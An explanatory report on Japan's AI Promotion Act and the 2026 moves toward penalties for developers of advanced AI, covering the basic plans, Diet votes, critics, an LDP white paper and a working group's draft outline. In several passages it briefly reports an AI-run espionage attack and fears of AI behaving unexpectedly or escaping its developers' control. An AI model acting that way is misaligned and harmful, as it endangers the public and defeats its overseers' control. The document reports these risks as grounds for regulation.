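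Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was more specific at the headquarters meeting four days earlier. She asked for a staff of 200 at the institute and said more than 100,000 officials should be able to use Gennai, the government's own AI platform, from May 2026. She promised to invest more than 1 trillion yen in AI measures, according to the Cabinet Office's record. These were political commitments, not part of the plan. She told Onoda to add investment targets, along with reforms of rules, training and data policy, by the following summer.

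### The revision of 2026

The first plan was due for revision about once a year, but the government released a new draft after six months, on 19 June 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) attributes the early revision to rapid advances in the technology. The draft put particular emphasis on cyberattacks, in light of advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

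The new plan concentrates on agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks themselves) and on what the government calls AI sovereignty, which means not depending too heavily on any one country or company. The government wants Japanese industry to specialise in AI for particular fields and in AI that controls robots and other machines, areas where factories and hospitals have data that foreign developers lack.

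The draft that went to the headquarters has more figures than the first plan. It reports that Gennai's rollout had reached 180,000 officials, well above Takaichi's number. A footnote gives expected investment up to 2040: 23.1 trillion yen for field-specific AI, 10.5 trillion for physical AI and 68 trillion for related semiconductors. These sums combine public and private money, so whether investment reaches them depends mostly on companies that the plan can't bind.

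The draft would also expand the headquarters' duties to include gathering information from across the government on incidents, foreign developments and model evaluations, and getting ministries to review their own AI rules. A larger secretariat would support it, and a new team in the Cabinet Secretariat would coordinate AI and digital reform. People harmed by AI would have more public advice desks to turn to.

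The draft calls for quicker and more flexible investigations under Article 16. It also commits the government to keep reviewing the Act so that it can respond more effectively to risks from highly capable models.

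## How was the Act debated, and why is the government now proposing penalties?

The government justified the bill that became the Act by saying that Japan was behind in AI and that many Japanese people were uneasy about the technology. The Cabinet Office made this case in a single page of international comparisons.

### Do the government's figures support the law?

| | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
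|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2023 | $0.7 billion | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | not given |
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Companies that use generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

The investment data come from Stanford University's AI Index, the data on use from Japan's communications ministry, and the data on attitudes from a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG.

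Japan attracted far less private investment in AI in 2023 than the leading countries. Britain, which ranked third, attracted more than five times as much, and the United States almost a hundred times as much, though the American economy was less than seven times the size of Japan's. These figures can't show that a light law would help, because Japan had no binding rules specific to AI that year, so such rules can't have caused the shortfall.

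The attitudes survey provides a better argument for legislating, though it could equally support a stricter law. In the government's defence, the survey doesn't show what kind of regulation people had in mind, and some may have been content with guidelines. It is also unclear how much distrust of the rules discourages people from using AI. Only 30 percent of Americans thought current rules were good enough, yet Americans were five times as likely as Japanese people to use generative AI.

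Generative AI use was still low in parts of the Japanese economy long after the Act passed. *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026), 日本時事新聞's account of an October 2026 expert panel meeting, gives rates of 8.9 percent in medicine and care and 12.4 percent in logistics and transport.

### The votes and the committees' conditions

In the spring of 2025 the LDP and its partner Komeito held 215 of the 465 seats in the House of Representatives, 18 short of a majority, so they needed opposition votes to pass bills there. They still had a majority in the House of Councillors.

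The coalition got more support for the bill than it needed. The Constitutional Democratic Party, the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People all backed it in the upper house on 28 May, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). Any one of the three had enough lower-house seats to make up the coalition's shortfall. It is unclear whether they would also have voted for a stricter bill.

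The Japan News also reported that the Act lets the government publish the names of companies that use generative AI for unscrupulous purposes. The Act does not expressly grant this power, so some readers may have thought the law was stronger than it was.

The Cabinet Committees of both houses attached supplementary resolutions to the bill. Such resolutions set out how members expect the government to apply a law, but have no legal force. On 24 April, the lower house's committee asked the government to treat human dignity as a basic condition of AI development and to promote research on alignment, which it described as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. It also asked the government to weigh AI's benefits as well as its risks, and to teach people about both.

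The committee's most specific demand was about deepfake pornography, especially images made from pictures of children. It asked for strict policing under existing laws, protection for victims and more removal requests to website operators. It also told the government to look for more effective measures and act on the results. Members noted that most generative AI services used in Japan came from foreign companies and had trouble with Japanese, and they wanted support for domestic services built on Japanese language models.

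The upper house committee repeated the points on dignity, alignment, benefits and education. Keita Nakayama of Waseda University quotes two further requests in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025). One was to protect trade secrets and spare companies excessive burdens and disclosure. The other was to consider regulation if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could hardly handle, with stricter rules for greater risks.

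The committee accepted a law without penalties, but its second request named a condition for reconsidering. Eighteen months later, a government working group used nearly the same test to justify an amendment.

### Critics outside the Diet

The creative industries had taken an interest from the start. Newspaper publishers, record companies, a music copyright society and an anime association commented on the study group's draft report, according to the secretariat's summary of the comments.

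Copyright remained contentious after the Act passed. In August 2026, a government expert panel approved draft principles on transparency for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The principles apply to both Japanese and foreign companies, but are not binding and carry no penalties. The Communist Party was not among the parties that The Japan News listed as supporting the Act. In the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026) called the regulation gutted and complained that the government had neglected the protection of rights.

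In its 2026 white paper, the LDP argues that the government should use its existing powers more. After a foreign company's video generator produced content resembling famous Japanese works, requests from the government or the party brought some improvement. The party wants the Cabinet Office to ask operators of services that often produce infringing material how they trained their models and what they are doing to prevent infringement, and then to issue guidance under the Act. It also favours licensing deals and warns that an endless fight between rights holders and AI companies would hollow out both industries.

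Such requests are a weak answer to Akahata's complaint about penalties, because a company can still refuse them. The white paper recognises this problem elsewhere.

Nakayama accepts that leaving out penalties may protect Japan's competitiveness, but argues that companies still can't tell from the Act what is legal, and that this uncertainty could itself discourage innovation. This is a fair description of the problem, though the Act is only partly to blame. It bans nothing, so a company's legal risk comes mainly from other laws, such as those on copyright and personal data. Adding penalties to the Act would do little to clarify those laws.

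Nakayama also points out that the Act doesn't settle who is liable when a product that uses AI injures someone. The researcher, the manufacturer or the owner could be liable. The government plans to study liability, but that doesn't help a victim today. Third, Nakayama worries that ministries will work in isolation. The AI Strategy Headquarters should reduce that risk, though its meetings are very short.

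Even so, Nakayama sees value in the Act, which gives officials a legal basis for acting on AI, and expects it to influence the laws for particular industries. In *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), written before the bill passed, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka similarly called it a short but important law because it showed where Japan stood on AI legislation.

### The party asks for penalties

The LDP's AI and web3 Subcommittee published its AI White Paper 2.0 on 19 May 2026, almost a year after the Act passed. The AI White Paper 2.0 argued that Japan had few effective ways to deal with AI problems that existing laws don't cover. The LDP lawmakers also objected that Japanese officials usually start drafting a law only after a serious accident or other harm has shown the need for it. They wrote that AI moves too fast for this approach, so the legislature should keep reviewing and updating binding law before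 harm occurs.

This reverses part of the reasoning behind the Act. The study group had treated the speed of AI development as a reason to be cautious about regulation, while the subcommittee treats it as a reason to regulate earlier. Neither argument is complete, because the government may address the wrong risk if it acts early and may be too late to prevent damage if it waits. The right timing depends largely on how easily it can change the rules later.

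The actual proposals were more cautious than the argument. The subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to do two things:

- examine stronger measures, including penalties, against operators that in bad faith ignore requests under Article 16;
- keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important as social infrastructure should have to report on their safety arrangements.

In the meantime, the Cabinet Office was to actively use Article 16 as it stood. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026) mentioned that fines might be introduced, but the English edition of the white paper refers only to penalties and sets no amount.

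The LDP argued that Japan needed penalties because, in an emergency, it must not have less information than the United States, Europe and China, which have broad powers under their own AI laws. The volunteers who wrote the 2024 party draft had made much the same argument, and the white paper cites their draft in support of safety reporting.

The subcommittee could also point to new events. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large espionage operation in which AI carried out most of the attack by itself. In April 2026 it emerged that the company's Mythos model could find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software, and Anthropic withheld it from general release. These cases are a good reason to learn early what a model can do. They less clearly support penalties for ignoring information requests, since Anthropic itself disclosed the espionage operation.

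### The working group of autumn 2026

The government moved from studying the issue to drafting a law within a few weeks. A new working group under the AI Strategy Headquarters' expert panel first met on 28 October 2026. Its task was to review the legal system in response to fears that people could misuse highly capable AI, or that such AI could behave unexpectedly and endanger lives.

It had seven members, according to 日本時事新聞. Joji Shishido, a University of Tokyo professor, chaired it. Naoto Ikegai, Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, three of the five people who wrote the 2024 party draft, were also members. The others were the computer scientist Naoaki Okazaki, Yosuke Okada of the AI company ABEJA, and Miho Naganuma of the business federation Keidanren.

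Akihisa Shiozaki, formerly the AI project team's executive director and now state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the meeting. He said that debating only whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. The party's white paper makes a similar argument. On 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review the Act and related systems.

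The members disagreed about how much needed fixing. According to the minutes, which do not name speakers, one member thought some disclosure might now need binding law, given the mixed results of Article 16. Another pointed out that Article 16 covers cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, so it is unclear whether the state can demand a report when harm is only likely. Existing industry laws mostly regulate the use of AI, leaving the development and testing of models without rules.

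Others didn't want an AI law to cover every risk that privacy or industry laws could handle, and they warned that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether the law applied to them.

By the second meeting, on 11 November, the secretariat had narrowed the field. It divided AI systems into those above a certain level of performance and the rest, and risks into specified risks and the rest. It saw a strong need for binding law only where a high-performance system posed a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. For that one category, the secretariat proposed four elements:

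1. a duty on AI companies to take safety measures against the specified risks;
2. reports from companies to the government;
3. a government power to recommend measures;
4. a government power to issue orders, with penalties for disobeying them.

IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), relaying a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, said the penalties are meant to let the government act against malicious companies that refuse to discuss a problem. The government planned to publish its full reform plan by the end of the year.

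### What the companies wanted

Six companies appeared before the working group on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to 日本時事新聞, the Cabinet Office did not release the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI.

Anthropic went furthest in accepting regulation. It called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It said the law could require reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several governments, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process should count.

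Google wanted much less, and asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a company releases a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google thought they should fit the existing system for cyber incidents and cover only cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. That limit would defeat much of the purpose, because the working group wanted the government to be able to collect information when serious harm was only likely.

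SB Intuitions, which develops models in Japan, worried about uneven enforcement. If the law didn't reach services run from abroad, companies that took precautions in Japan would bear most of the cost. Members of the working group had raised the same objection in October. The companies' other requests were mostly to protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate paperwork, and the working group accepted many of them.

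### A narrow duty with indirect penalties

The working group's draft outline of 18 November kept the four elements and added a larger role for the AI Safety Institute. It also divided reporting into reports that companies must make after serious harm and reports that the government can demand.

The drafters still opposed regulating AI development and use as such, and saw no need to change the government's basic policy of promoting AI. They limited the new duties to risks such as cyberattacks, unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption, and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Deepfake pornography and copyright infringement would stay under existing laws and guidelines, so the amendment would probably not have helped the government much when X failed to answer its request about Grok's sexualised images.

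The state could penalise a developer only if it failed to comply with a request for a report or an instruction to fix a problem. Neglecting safety would not be punishable in itself. This protects companies from prosecution over vague safety standards, but it also means a company could neglect a serious risk without penalty until officials noticed it. The reporting rules and the institute's technical skill are therefore very important.

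The threshold for coverage was still undecided. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took at least 10^25 computing operations. California and some other American states set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26. One member of the working group argued that capable models would need less and less computing, so Japan should also measure what they can do. The draft outline likewise defines its scope by capability, covering AI that could play a central part in causing serious harm. But it gives no figure or test, so a company with a borderline model would not yet know whether the law applied to it.

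Foreign services would fall under the law if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. Companies that only built another developer's model into their own products would probably have lighter duties or none. This answers the complaint about fairness to Japanese companies in principle, but the law could be hard to enforce. The government can deal with Anthropic and OpenAI through their offices in Japan. It would have far more trouble with a developer that has no office there, or with a downloadable model whose maker nobody can identify.

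The drafters explained the government's change of mind, so soon after it passed a law without penalties, by citing growing fears of serious harm in 2026 and binding laws in Europe and California. They also disclosed that some companies had refused to cooperate with investigations under Article 16. Their refusal is the most direct evidence against the Act's design, because the study group had relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. But the evidence is hard to assess because the drafters didn't identify the companies or the investigations.

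### The outline of 27 November

Nine days later, a government panel outlined the bill. Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and AI operators would have to report serious incidents. The government could make recommendations, issue orders and punish businesses that disobeyed the orders. The Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News suggests that the drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Kyodo's account, relayed by the Chinese site IT之家 in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), focused more on the danger that AI might escape its developers' control.

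Neither account gives the size of the penalties. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and up to a year in prison, but these details are unconfirmed. If the figure is right, the largest fine would be much smaller than the EU's maximum for providers of general-purpose models, which is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a large developer, prison or a public order might matter more than the fine.

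The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. It is in a much stronger position than in 2025, because the LDP's two-thirds majority in the lower house can override the upper house if the opposition blocks the bill there.
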